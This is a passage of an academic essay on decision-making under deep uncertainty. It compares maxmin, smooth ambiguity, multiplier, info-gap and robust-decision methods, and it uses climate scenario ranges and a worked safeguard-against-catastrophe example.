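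The maxmin version has another drawback. Suppose she has no other stake in the catastrophe, and uses her low-confidence range for tickets that pay up to 100 units and her high-confidence range for larger ones. A ticket that pays 100 units if the catastrophe happens is worth 0.5 units to her (0.5% of 100), while one that pays 200 is worth only 0.2 (0.1% of 200). She prefers the first, although the second pays more in a catastrophe and the same otherwise. Hill's axioms permit this because they require her to respect such comparisons only between acts with equal stakes. Hill also has a version that assigns the stakes to the choice as a whole, so that she judges both tickets by the same set. But it ranks one option above another only when that option is better under every prior in the set, and over a range of 0.1% to 5% the safeguard is better under some priors and worse under others.

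A little experimental evidence counts against the maxim. *Evidential Reasoning in a Network Usage Prediction Testbed* (2013) describes programs that bet on facts such as whether a user was logged on to a computer network. The ratio of gains to losses was 4.0 for a program using 70% confidence intervals and 4.8 for one using 90% intervals. A program that varied the level did best, at 5.3, but it used the lower level for larger bets. The comparison covered only 40 queries. The programs could also abstain when an interval was too wide to settle a bet, so greater caution meant passing up more gains. Someone facing a catastrophe cannot abstain in this way, because doing nothing leaves her exposed to the full loss.

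Ranking priors helps when evidence arrives. Suppose each prior in a set fixes the probability of catastrophe per period at a single value, and 100 periods pass without one. Updating by Bayes' rule does not narrow this set, because a prior that fixes the probability at 5% still does so afterwards. Yet that prior gave 100 periods without a catastrophe a probability of only 0.6%, while a prior of 0.5% gave them 61%. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, suggests that giving such a low probability to what happened may be a reason to disregard a prior afterwards. A decision maker with a ranking can move the prior outwards without declaring it impossible.

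### Probabilities over priors

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji removed the edge in a different way in 2005. Their smooth model gives every prior π a probability weight μ(π) and values an act f, as Hill sets it out, at

Σ μ(π) φ(EU_π(f)),

where EU_π(f) is the act's expected utility under π. If φ is a straight line, the decision maker simply averages. If φ is concave, priors under which the act does badly count for more than their weights alone would imply. The weights encode how probable she finds each prior, and the curvature of φ encodes how much she dislikes not knowing which is right.

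Recall the decision maker with a weight of 0.8 on a prior of 0.5% and 0.2 on a prior of 3.5%, who declines the safeguard if she acts on her average of 1.1%. Now let φ(u) = −e^(−au), where a larger a means a sharper curve. Her expected losses under the two priors are 5 and 35 units without the safeguard, and 6.5 and 33.5 with it. She adopts it when

0.2(e^(35a) − e^(33.5a)) > 0.8(e^(6.5a) − e^(5a)),

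which simplifies to e^(28.5a) > 4, or a greater than about 0.049. At that point she chooses as if the two priors had equal weights.

A remote prior can determine the decision even when its weight is very small. If the two priors are 0.5% and 30%, an expected-utility maximiser adopts the safeguard only when the second has a weight above about 5%. With a = 0.05, a weight of one in 24 million is enough. As a grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin over every prior with a positive weight, however small. Choosing which priors get a weight of exactly zero is then the same problem as choosing which priors to include.

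The smooth model also raises the question of why a person who can put probabilities on priors would not average them and act on the result. Someone who doesn't may treat a 20% chance of a 50% chance of winning differently from a 10% chance of winning. Marinacci answers that physical randomness and ignorance about a mechanism are different kinds of uncertainty, and that people may reasonably dislike the ignorance more.

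Hill tests this answer on three cases. In the first, experts are very confident in a distribution that describes physical randomness. In the second, they are equally confident in the same distribution, but it describes their ignorance of a mechanism. In the third, it again describes their ignorance, but they have no confidence in it and report it only because they are pressed for a figure. Under the smooth model, a policymaker can treat the first two cases differently, although the experts are equally confident in both, and must treat the last two alike, although the experts' confidence differs. This is a strong objection to using φ to represent confidence. It doesn't apply if φ is treated purely as a taste, but the taste then needs some other justification.

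### When the set collapses into one prior

Averaging produces a single credence only if the weights are definite numbers that obey the laws of probability, and the decision maker would adopt any of the priors as her own credence if she learned that it was correct. Even then, she will act on the average only if φ is linear.

A ranking does not meet the first condition, but it can still narrow the range. Suppose she judges only that 0.5% is at least as probable as 3.5%. The weight on 3.5% could then be anything from 0 to one half, and her average anything from 0.5% to 2%. An expected-utility maximiser would not strictly prefer the safeguard under any weighting that fits her ranking, but someone applying maxmin to the same two priors would choose it. So it matters whether "more credible" means "more probable". The IPCC tells its authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. Hill's theory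 uses only the order of the sets and never averages over them.

In *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, Levi (1982) calls a prior permissible if a person may use it to calculate expected utilities. He argues that permissible priors are neither true nor false, so none is more probable or reliable than another, and someone who drops one runs no risk of error. In his view, Gärdenfors and Sahlin mistakenly treat priors as hypotheses.

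He argues that the mistake leads to a contradiction. Suppose Miss Julie is sure that either 0.9 or 0.1 is the true probability that a player will win, and gives 0.9 a weight of x. Her own probability must then be

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x).

Unless x is 0 or 1, this differs from both figures, so she should act on a probability that she had ruled out. If she is unsure of x, the same problem arises one level up. To postpone it indefinitely, she would have to allow every possible distribution of weights, and then she could not rank one prior above another. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) similarly asks why the probability of a distribution should be certain when the distribution itself is not.

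Levi does allow probabilities for objective chances. A coin's chance of landing heads is a property of the coin, so a person can be more or less confident that it is 0.5. If the weighted priors describe chances, there is no contradiction, but the person's own credence is then the weighted average of those chances, and she is an ordinary Bayesian. It is also unclear whether an unprecedented catastrophe has an objective chance.

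His argument shows that confidence should not be treated as the probability that a prior is true, but it is less convincing against the idea of confidence itself. Someone who has seen a million draws from one urn and none from another may estimate a 50% chance of drawing black from each, yet she plainly has more reason to rely on the first estimate. She can recognize this without thinking of either estimate as a hypothesis that might be true.

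### Penalties in place of an edge

Instead of excluding distant priors, a decision maker can penalise them. The variational rule adds a penalty c(π) to an act's expected utility under each prior and then takes the minimum, so a prior matters only if it is damaging enough to outweigh its penalty. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule is the special case in which the penalty is λ times the prior's relative entropy from the baseline. In terms of losses, the decision maker judges each option by the largest value, over all q, of

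expected loss under q − λ × (relative entropy of q from the baseline).

Suppose the baseline in the running example is 1% and λ is 1,350. A probability of 2% raises the expected loss of declining by 10 units and carries a penalty of about 5. A probability of 30% raises it by 290 units but carries a penalty of about 1,050, so it does not affect her choice. With these figures, she is almost indifferent between adopting the safeguard and declining it. She would adopt it at a lower λ and decline it at a higher one.

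Here λ sets the penalty, in units of loss, for departing from the baseline, so its effect depends on the stakes. With a λ of 1,000, she buys the large safeguard but refuses the small insurance, because when the possible loss is only 1 unit, no departure from the baseline could raise the expected loss enough to justify its penalty. The multiplier rule thus produces the pattern Hill recommends without needing a separate cautiousness coefficient, although its inventors did not derive it from his maxim.

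*Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) interprets a penalty parameter of this kind as a researcher's confidence in her prior, though it acknowledges that the parameter was not originally motivated this way. The econometricians Raffaella Giacomini, Toru Kitagawa and Harald Uhlig interpret the radius of an entropy ball similarly, with a smaller radius expressing more confidence in the benchmark prior.

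In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) interpret the penalty λ as a measure of fear. They prove that, for people with the same utility function, a lower λ corresponds exactly to greater aversion to misspecification, the possibility that none of the models is correct. A timid person who trusts her baseline model could therefore have the same λ as a bold person who doubts hers. Hill makes the same complaint about variational rules in general, which, unlike his own theory, do not separate belief from taste.

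Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a criterion that starts from a list of "structured" models, which have some scientific motivation, such as a set of climate models. The decision maker suspects that all of them are wrong, so she also considers every other distribution, with a penalty that depends on its distance from the nearest model on the list. If these penalties are infinite, she is applying maxmin to the list. If they are finite, the unlisted distributions serve as what the paper calls a "protective belt".

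Suppose the list contains models that put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.2%, 0.8% and 1.5%. Under ordinary maxmin, a decision maker declines the safeguard, because all three probabilities are below 2%. Under the new criterion with a relative-entropy penalty, the decision maker adopts it if λ is below about 3,250. Removing the 1.5% model lowers that threshold to about 1,020, so a decision maker with a λ of 2,000 switches from adopting to declining. The criterion allows for models outside the list, but the decision still depends heavily on which models are on it, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take the list as given.

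They also offer a version in which the decision maker assigns probabilities to the listed models and a second parameter represents her doubts about those probabilities. They interpret a model's probability as her belief that it is the best approximation on the list to the correct model, rather than her belief that it is correct, because she thinks the listed models may all be wrong. The claim that a model is the best approximation is true or false, so Levi's objection does not apply to it wherever it makes sense to speak of a correct model.

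### A radius calculated from beliefs

Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, try to tie the size of the set directly to what a decision maker has learned. Their agent has a Bayesian belief about which of several environments it is in. The agent guards against every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of β times the entropy of that belief, which is

−Σ b(z) ln b(z),

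where b(z) is the probability of environment z. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all environments are equally likely, so the set shrinks to a point as the agent learns.

In the worked example, the agent can crawl or sprint across a bridge. Sprinting is quicker but leads to a fall if the environment is hostile. The agent crawls until its probability that the environment is benign reaches 98.3%. An expected-utility maximiser would switch at the same point, because the worst case in the robust set lowers the value of both actions by the same amount there.

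In the running example, the belief that gives 0.5% a weight of 0.8 and 3.5% a weight of 0.2 has an entropy of about 0.50. If the two outcomes are one unit apart and β is 1, the upper probability is the belief's average probability, 1.1%, plus 50 percentage points, or about 51%. Under maxmin, the safeguard is worth buying whenever β exceeds about 0.018. Entropy therefore determines how the radius changes as beliefs sharpen, but its overall size depends on the value someone chooses for β.

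Entropy also ignores what the competing priors imply. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the same radius if the priors were 0.5% and 0.6%, although the decision maker would then have almost nothing to be unsure about. And a person who is certain for no good reason gets a radius of zero, when a measure of well-founded confidence should give her a large one.

### Why should the edges be sharp?

Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems absurd to say that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is exactly 54%, but a range of exactly 12% to 74% seems no better. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that a set with precise endpoints misdescribes a vague state of mind just as a precise credence does.

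A defender could make the endpoints vague too, saying that the upper bound lies somewhere between 2.5% and 4%. Then 2.5% and 4% are sharp, and the same question arises about them. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it resembles the regress that Levi found in weights on priors. A confidence ranking helps somewhat, because it can contain a continuous series of sets without privileging any one boundary. But the cautiousness coefficient still has to select exactly one set for each decision. The smooth model likewise needs exact weights and an exact φ, and the multiplier rule needs an exact λ.

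The IPCC describes the boundaries of its probability terms as "fuzzy", so a reader who learns that something is "likely" should not make much of the difference between 65% and 66%. This is sensible in a report, but a decision rule cannot use a fuzzy boundary unless an exact cutoff is specified.

Rinard concludes that a description of someone's opinion sometimes cannot be both fully accurate and as specific as possible. It may be accurate to say that a person thinks the catastrophe is clearly less probable than heads on a coin toss, but inaccurate to give any exact upper bound. Defenders of sets can accept this and treat the bounds as an idealisation, as physicists do when they give a cloud a definite surface. The idealisation is harmless for many decisions. The safeguard's break-even probability is 2%, so if the person's confidence fades somewhere between 3% and 5%, every bound she might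 reasonably choose leads a maxmin decision maker to adopt the safeguard. If it fades between 1.5% and 3%, the break-even probability falls within that range, so she cannot tell by introspection which side of 2% her bound is on and has to decide where to put it.

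## The view that scenario ranges need only plausibility

Analysts who plan water systems, flood defences and climate policy usually set ranges without asking how confident anyone is in a prior. They include every future they consider plausible, meaning one that a sensible planner would want to prepare for, and look for a policy that does reasonably well across the whole range. Because they assign no probabilities to these futures, people with very different credences can accept the same range.

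If this view is right, a decision maker needs neither probabilities nor a ranking of priors. But she still needs a standard of plausibility and a way to compare policies that do well in different futures, and either can involve judgments of likelihood.

### Agreement on a policy without agreement on the odds

The best-known method of this kind is Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed around 2000. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as ordinary analysis run backwards. Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best response. But people tend to argue about the prediction or trust it too much under deep uncertainty, when they do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or the model. Robust Decision Making starts with a proposed plan. Analysts simulate the plan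 on a computer hundreds or thousands of times, varying the assumptions, and look for the conditions in which the plan fails.

In 2007, for example, Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee that compensated insurers for losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. A RAND team ran a model with 17 uncertain inputs and found that the result depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than 40 billion dollars in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The two agencies had set that share at zero. At almost any other value, renewal saved taxpayers money. Two members of Congress who expected very different shares could therefore both vote for renewal, and Congress did renew the guarantee.

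In the running example, advisers who put the probability of the catastrophe at 3%, 10% and 40% likewise all favour the safeguard, because their figures are all above 2%. If another adviser says 0.5%, they no longer all agree, and the group has to decide whether that figure is plausible enough to count. Lempert and his co-authors are right that people can often agree on an action without agreeing on a forecast, but the choice of plausible range can determine whether they agree.

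When no plan does best in every future, analysts often count the futures in which each plan fails. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, tested its 2005 plan in 200 simulated futures. The plan failed in about 120 of them, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed mainly when precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount of it reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all in the same future. Monitoring conditions and updating the plan every few years cut the number of failures to about 30, and the version the agency chose failed in 25. Lempert and colleagues call the 200 cases "statistically representative", but a sample can be representative only of some probability distribution over futures, and a different distribution could have changed all three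 counts.

### Where the bounds enter

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), an early study, shows in detail how analysts arrive at a range. It compares a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax combined with subsidies for low-emission energy technologies. Lempert (2025) still uses this comparison to illustrate the method in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. In the model, producers choose among three kinds of energy technology, learn from existing users, and may pay less for a new technology as more producers adopt it. A subsidy can pay for itself if early adopters create enough knowledge and cost savings for everyone else.

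The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them highly uncertain. Citing earlier research, Robalino and Lempert limited the elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs, which measures how much higher energy costs slow growth, to between 0 and 0.1. They limited the share of other producers that each producer consults in a period to between 0 and 20%, without citing a source. They discarded combinations of values that failed to reproduce the energy markets and carbon emissions of 1995, or in which a new technology grew from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. Using a search algorithm, they found 1,611 combinations that passed, and they used these to represent the whole space of plausible futures.

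These exclusions have different justifications. A combination that gets 1995 wrong contradicts the record, so the evidence view would exclude it too. The 20-year limit is a forecast that energy technologies will continue to spread more slowly than that, as they always had.

The 1,611 combinations are spread unevenly across the ranges. Their elasticity averages 0.016, below the range's midpoint of 0.05, and the exponent that governs climate damage averages 0.5 on a range from 0 to 3. The largest elasticity that Robalino and Lempert list is 0.145, which is above their upper bound. The search, the constraints or both may have caused the unevenness. Whatever the cause, a policy's success rate across these combinations would mostly reflect how it performed at low elasticities and low damages.

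Robalino and Lempert varied five important parameters over a grid and measured each policy's regret. The tax alone did better in what they call the classical limit, where producers have similar preferences, learn little from one another and gain little from increased production. The tax and subsidies together did better once these effects became significant. They found that the subsidies were justified if the probability of significant effects was at least about one third (odds of 1 to 2). This is a break-even probability, like the 2% in the running example. To map it, they divided the probability of a non-classical world equally among five grid points, from mildly to strongly non-classical. Someone who thought the mild cases much more likely than the strong ones could get a different threshold.

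Finally, Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 points across the full ranges for exceptions. Apart from the cases already on their map, the tax alone performed best only when producers learned nothing, when they learned little and had identical preferences, or when the elasticity was exactly zero. Starting the elasticity range at zero required a decision that zero was worth including, though not a stated probability. If the range had started at 0.01, the search would have missed the last exception, and the subsidies would have looked slightly more robust.

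### Counting futures

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask what it means for a policy to perform well over a "wide" range. They argue that robustness appeals partly because other rules give a few priors too much influence. The best policy under someone's best guess may be disastrous under most of the other priors that the evidence allows, and maxmin depends only on the most pessimistic prior for each option. This complaint requires that the priors against a policy can outnumber those in favour. But an interval contains infinitely many priors, so comparing the two sides requires a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each part of the set. A measure that gives the whole set a size of 1 has the same mathematical form as a probability distribution.

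The history of the method supports their suspicion. Its advocates cite the domain criterion as an inspiration. Starr proposed this criterion in the 1960s for choices under complete ignorance. It gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and selects the option that is best under the largest share of them. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of an initial decision by the share of acceptable long-run plans that it left open. They noted that this is equivalent to treating all the plans as equally probable, with a utility of 1 for an acceptable plan and 0 for any other.

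In the running example, the way an analyst counts futures can reverse the recommendation. Let p be the probability of catastrophe per year, with a plausible range from 0.1% to 10%. Robust Decision Making often looks for a policy with small regret across many futures. If a regret of up to 1 unit counts as small, adopting the safeguard has small regret when p is at least 1%, and declining it has small regret when p is at most 3%. When futures are spaced evenly in p, adopting has small regret in about 91% of them and declining in about 29%, which favors adopting. When they are spaced evenly in the logarithm of p, the shares are 50% and about 74%, which favors declining.

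If an analyst spaces futures evenly by probability, adopting has small regret in 91% of them, which is (10 − 1)/(10 − 0.1), and declining does in 29%, which is (3 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1). A colleague describes the same futures by the average wait before a catastrophe, 1/p, which runs from 10 to 1,000 years. Adopting has small regret if the wait is at most 100 years, and declining does if it is at least 33.3 years. If the colleague spaces futures evenly by waiting time, adopting has small regret in 9% of them (90/990) and declining does in 98% (966.7/990).

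| Futures evenly spaced by | Adopting has small regret | Declining has small regret | More robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability per year | 91% | 29% | Adopt |
| Order of magnitude of the probability | 50% | 74% | Decline |
| Average wait in years | 9% | 98% | Decline |

The analysts agree about the bounds and about which results are satisfactory. They disagree only about spacing, which neither of them would call a probability judgment. Yet counting by probability gives the same advice as a Bayesian calculation with a uniform distribution over p. If r is the largest regret that counts as small, and the probabilities are in percentage points, adopting succeeds when p is at least 2 − r and declining succeeds when p is at most 2 + r. If both limits lie inside the range, adopting has the larger share when

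U − (2 − r) > (2 + r) − L, or (L + U)/2 > 2.

The midpoint is the mean of a uniform distribution, so a Bayesian who spread her credence evenly over the range would adopt in exactly the same cases. The condition no longer depends on the tolerance r, and it is the same as the minimax-regret condition from the first section.

The match does not hold on every scale. If the analyst spaces futures by order of magnitude, the mean of p is 2.15%, so a Bayesian with that distribution would adopt, while the count favours declining. They differ because the count does not reflect how badly a policy fails. Declining has a regret of 8 units when p is 10%, but that future counts no more against it than one with a regret of 1.1 units.

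Spacing also matters when analysts only want to know what makes a plan fail. Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) describes a study of Californian water demand that tested a plan at 500 points in a space of 16 uncertain factors. An algorithm looked for simple combinations of conditions that contained many of the plan's failures. The study chose two, which together contained 75% of the failures, although the plan succeeded at nearly 40% of the points inside them. Analysts using this method spread the points evenly between limits set by experts. Helgeson notes that a factor with wider limits will tend to explain more of the variation in a plan's success. So experts who are very unsure about a factor make it look more important.

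### Can a measure be something other than a probability?

Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply in defense of robustness. A probability distribution covers possibilities of which exactly one is true. If priors are not rival candidates for the truth, as Levi also held, then a measure of how many priors support a policy is not a probability. In that case, nobody can use it to average the set of priors into one precise credence.

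They compare the priors to voters. Starr's criterion works like plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favourite. Suppose 60% of the priors favour combining a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% favour the tax alone. If the menu includes two versions of the combination and its support splits evenly between them, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Approval voting, which lets voters support every option they find acceptable, avoids this, because most priors that favour one version would also support the other. This is a good reason to count the priors under which an option does satisfactorily, not just those under which it does best.

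But someone still has to decide how many votes the priors between 1% and 3% get. The figures in the table above would be the same if each value of p were a prior rather than a future. The reply therefore answers the objection that advocates of robustness are inconsistent because they reject probabilities for events and then rely on probabilities for priors. It does not help anyone choose a scale, and in the running example the choice of scale determines the result.

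Mogensen and Thorstad are themselves unsure how persuasive the reply is. Writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. Most studies also use sets of futures rather than sets of priors, and exactly one future will happen. A measure over futures therefore behaves just like a probability distribution, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of smuggling in probabilities "harder to evade" for these studies.

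Counting is harmless when one policy succeeds in every future where another does, and in some others, because its share is then at least as large on any scale. Defenders of the method can also decline to rank policies. Helgeson regards this kind of research mainly as advice on how to frame a decision, and Lempert and his co-authors have written that Robust Decision Making does not determine the best strategy. Planners can look at the futures in which each policy fails and judge for themselves how much each one matters. This describes many studies fairly, but a planner whose policies fail in different futures needs some view of which failures matter more, and it would be strange if likelihood played no part in that view.

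### Measuring outward from a best estimate

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory appears to remove the need for an outer bound. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Ben-Haim and two co-authors, who recommend "maximizing the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome". The analyst starts with a best estimate and a requirement, the worst result she will accept. She lets the possible error in her estimate grow from zero, notes how large it can get before each option might fail the requirement, and chooses the option that tolerates the largest error. The error can grow without limit, so she never has to name a worst case.

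In the running example, let p̃ be the estimate and K the largest acceptable expected loss. An option's robustness is the largest h for which its expected loss is at most K at every p with

|p − p̃| ≤ h.

Suppose the estimate is 1% and K is 30 units. Without the safeguard, the expected loss of 1,000p stays within 30 units until p reaches 3%, so declining has a robustness of 2 percentage points. With the safeguard, the expected loss of 2 + 900p stays within 30 units until p reaches about 3.11%. Adopting therefore has a robustness of about 2.11 points, so she adopts. If K is 15 units, the limits are 1.5% for declining and about 1.44% for adopting, so she declines. The options are equally robust when K is 20 units, because both keep the expected loss within K for probabilities up to 2%.

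The requirement now determines her choice in place of the upper bound, since setting K above 20 units leads to the same choice as setting U above 2%. But a requirement describes what she can bear, and she might take it from a budget or a regulation without consulting her beliefs. Oddly, she then buys the safeguard only if she can tolerate a large expected loss, because at low probabilities the safeguard costs more than it saves.

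The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich argues that info-gap theory is maxmin under another name, since the analyst checks the worst case for each size of error. He also objects that the theory examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate which, under severe uncertainty, may be little better than a guess. Suppose a parameter could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the estimate is 10. One policy fails at every value above 30, while another fails only between 25 and 26. Robustness is the largest error a policy can tolerate, which is 20 for the first and 15 for the second, so info-gap theory favours the first even though it fails over much more of the range.

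Ben-Haim answers that maxmin requires a worst case, which people facing severe uncertainty often cannot specify. He adds that someone who starts from a requirement may choose differently from someone who starts from a worst case. He also argues that, under certain conditions, the more robust option is more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. The safeguard meets those conditions when K is 30 units. Adopting it satisfies the requirement at every p up to 3.11%, which includes every p at which declining it does. Adopting is therefore at least as likely to succeed under any distribution over p, and the comparison does not depend on the estimate of 1%.

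Sniedovich's objection is stronger when the options fail in different directions. Suppose the decision maker requires a regret of at most 1 unit and estimates p at 1.9%. Adopting fails this requirement if p is below 1%, and declining fails it if p is above 3%. Declining therefore allows a larger error in percentage points, 1.1 against 0.9. But adopting allows a larger proportional error, since the estimate can be too high by a factor of 1.9 before adopting fails, and too low by a factor of only about 1.6 before declining fails. So even without an outer limit, she has to decide which errors count as equally large, and that decision determines her choice.

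### Why climate researchers dropped their highest scenario

Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether scenarios need probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was. The following year it combined them with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees by 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers could not tell whether the top of this range was a serious danger or a remote one. He warned that if the experts did not give probabilities, less qualified people would supply their own.

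Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in 2001 that the natural sciences base probabilities on repeated measurement, which is impossible for a society's future. Emissions also depend on choices people have not yet made. The two researchers feared that Schneider's approach would replace real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

This is a reasonable argument against giving a scenario a probability of, say, 12%, but it gives no basis for deciding where the range should end. The IPCC's scenario team left out what it called outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. It may have meant only that such cases were rare in the literature, but a planner who relied on the range would have treated them as too unlikely to matter.

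Later events supported Schneider's warning. About a decade after this exchange, researchers adopted four new pathways, and many studies presented the highest, RCP8.5, as "business as usual". In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi challenged its assumption that coal use would expand greatly. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that researchers should treat it as an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, partly because it closely matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005. RCP8.5 had no official probability, but the dispute was largely about how likely it was.

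Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios for the next international round of climate modelling, which will inform the next IPCC assessment. Their range of emissions for this century is narrower than the previous one. They write that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", and cite trends in the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They define plausible trajectories as those with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", so their stated reason for dropping the old upper end is a judgment about likelihood. They also mention the resources needed to run climate models, but that explains only why the set of scenarios is small.

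The lower end moved because many of the older trajectories there no longer fit the trends observed since 2020, a reason closer to the evidence view. For example, a pathway in which emissions fell sharply in the early 2020s conflicts with the record, however probable it once seemed.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities, because that would require methods and subjective judgments that many researchers do not share. But they also call plausibility a subjective judgment, and accept that the future may fall outside their range. Their highest scenario has to be "as high as plausible", and they expect people to consider it less likely than scenarios in the middle. They make a one-sided probability judgment by treating emissions well above that scenario as very unlikely.

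Some of their judgments are also conditional on climate change doing no damage. All the scenarios assume this because other researchers will use the results to estimate that damage. The assumption matters most for the highest scenario, where the damage would be greatest and could reduce economic activity and emissions. A scenario can therefore count as plausible under this assumption even if it would be much less likely without it.

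People who mistake an upper bound for a forecast can also misjudge progress. The new medium scenario implies about 1.7 degrees less warming by 2100 than RCP8.5. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* argues that policy and technology account for only about 0.7 degrees of that difference, because the average scenario without new policies led to roughly 3.5 degrees of warming, well below RCP8.5. Reducing the upper bound on emissions also doesn't rule out high warming. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of modelling groups, notes that warming could still exceed 4 degrees by 2100 under the new highest scenario, because the climate's response is uncertain.

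Calling a likelihood "non-negligible" also implies a numerical threshold, even if nobody states it. Any exact path of emissions has almost no chance of occurring, so the likelihood must be that of a group of futures, such as all those with emissions at least as high as a given path. On that reading, the highest plausible scenario is a percentile. Suppose two researchers both expect annual emissions late in the century to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 billion tonnes and a standard deviation of 10 billion. If the first treats a 5% chance as negligible and the second uses a threshold of 0.5%, the first will put the top of the range at about 56 billion tonnes and the second at about 66 billion.

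Whether a probability is negligible depends on the size of the loss. Suppose an analyst leaves out every event with a probability below 1%, and the catastrophe in the running example has a probability of 0.5%. At the original loss of 1,000 units, leaving it out does no harm, because the safeguard is not worth buying when the probability is below 2%. If the loss were 10,000 units, the break-even probability would be 0.2%, and a planner who relied on the analyst's range would turn down a safeguard worth two and a half times its price.

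## Whether admitting every prior avoids the judgment

A decision maker who does not want to say which likelihoods are negligible could use the vacuous set, which contains every prior. Levi defends indeterminate judgments, including "maximally indeterminate" ones.

The vacuous set also avoids the problem of spacing. No single prior can be uniform over both a quantity and its reciprocal, such as the yearly probability and the average wait. Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the set of all densities can be neutral on both scales, because for any two intervals of the same length, some densities give more probability to the first and others to the second.

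### What maxmin does with the vacuous set

For every outcome, the vacuous set includes a prior that makes that outcome certain. An option's worst expected loss is therefore its worst possible loss, and maxmin compares options only by that loss. If two reactor designs could both melt down and would do the same damage, maxmin ranks them equal, even if one design has melted down once every ten years of operation and the other never has.

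A maxmin decision maker with this set would pay 100 units for the safeguard because she admits every value of p but assigns a precise conditional probability to the safeguard's success. She assumes that it would avert exactly one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Suppose she also admits every prior about whether the safeguard works. One of them makes the catastrophe certain with or without it, so her worst loss is 1,000 units if she declines and 1,002 if she adopts. She now declines, and she would decline at any price above zero.

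Minimax regret is just as sensitive. If the safeguard may or may not avert the catastrophe, the largest regret is 998 units for declining and 2 for adopting, so she adopts. But if she excludes nothing, she must also admit that the safeguard might cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The largest regret for adopting then rises to 1,002, and she declines.

Other rules for sets of priors mostly leave her choice open. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, considers a choice between two bets on a claim, with the option of refusing both, when any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. The first bet wins 55 dollars if the claim is true and loses 45 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Maxmin requires refusing both. Levi's own rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the set.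 It permits either bet but not refusing, because at every probability at least one bet has an expected value of 5 dollars or more. If each bet instead wins 45 dollars or loses 55, E-admissibility permits all three options. With the safeguard's effect fixed at a tenth, it permits either adopting or declining at any price between 0 and 100 units.

Levi lets her break such ties by looking at the worst case, and he insists that doing so expresses her goals and values, not a judgment of probability. This seems right about someone who applies maxmin to a truly vacuous set. She has avoided judging how likely the catastrophe is, but she also cannot use anything she later learns about its likelihood.

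### Why the vacuous set stays vacuous

A person with a set of priors normally learns by updating each of them with Bayes' rule. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) notes that this turns a vacuous set of priors into a vacuous set of posteriors. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes the kind of prior that causes this, one that gives heads and tails equal probability on the first toss of a coin but makes tails almost certain on the second toss if the first lands heads. Under a similar prior, 50 years without a catastrophe would be evidence that one will happen next year.

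A clean record cannot rule out such priors, just as it could not rule out the earlier model that predicted disaster from tomorrow. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Karl Popper. In one hypothesis, all swans are white; in the other, all swans are black except those in Raleigh, which are white. An observer who never leaves Raleigh sees only white swans either way, so no sighting changes the odds between the two hypotheses. The vacuous set contains priors with every possible starting odds.

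She might therefore drop the strange priors and keep only well-behaved ones. Suppose she treats the trials as interchangeable and admits every Beta prior, a standard family for an unknown frequency. Two numbers describe a Beta prior. One is γ, the probability it gives the event on the first trial, and the other is λ, which measures how stubborn it is. After h events in n trials, its probability for the next trial is

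(γλ + h)/(λ + n).

The prior is equivalent to λ earlier trials in which the event happened a share γ of the time. As trials accumulate, λ matters less, so the estimate from every Beta prior converges on the true frequency.

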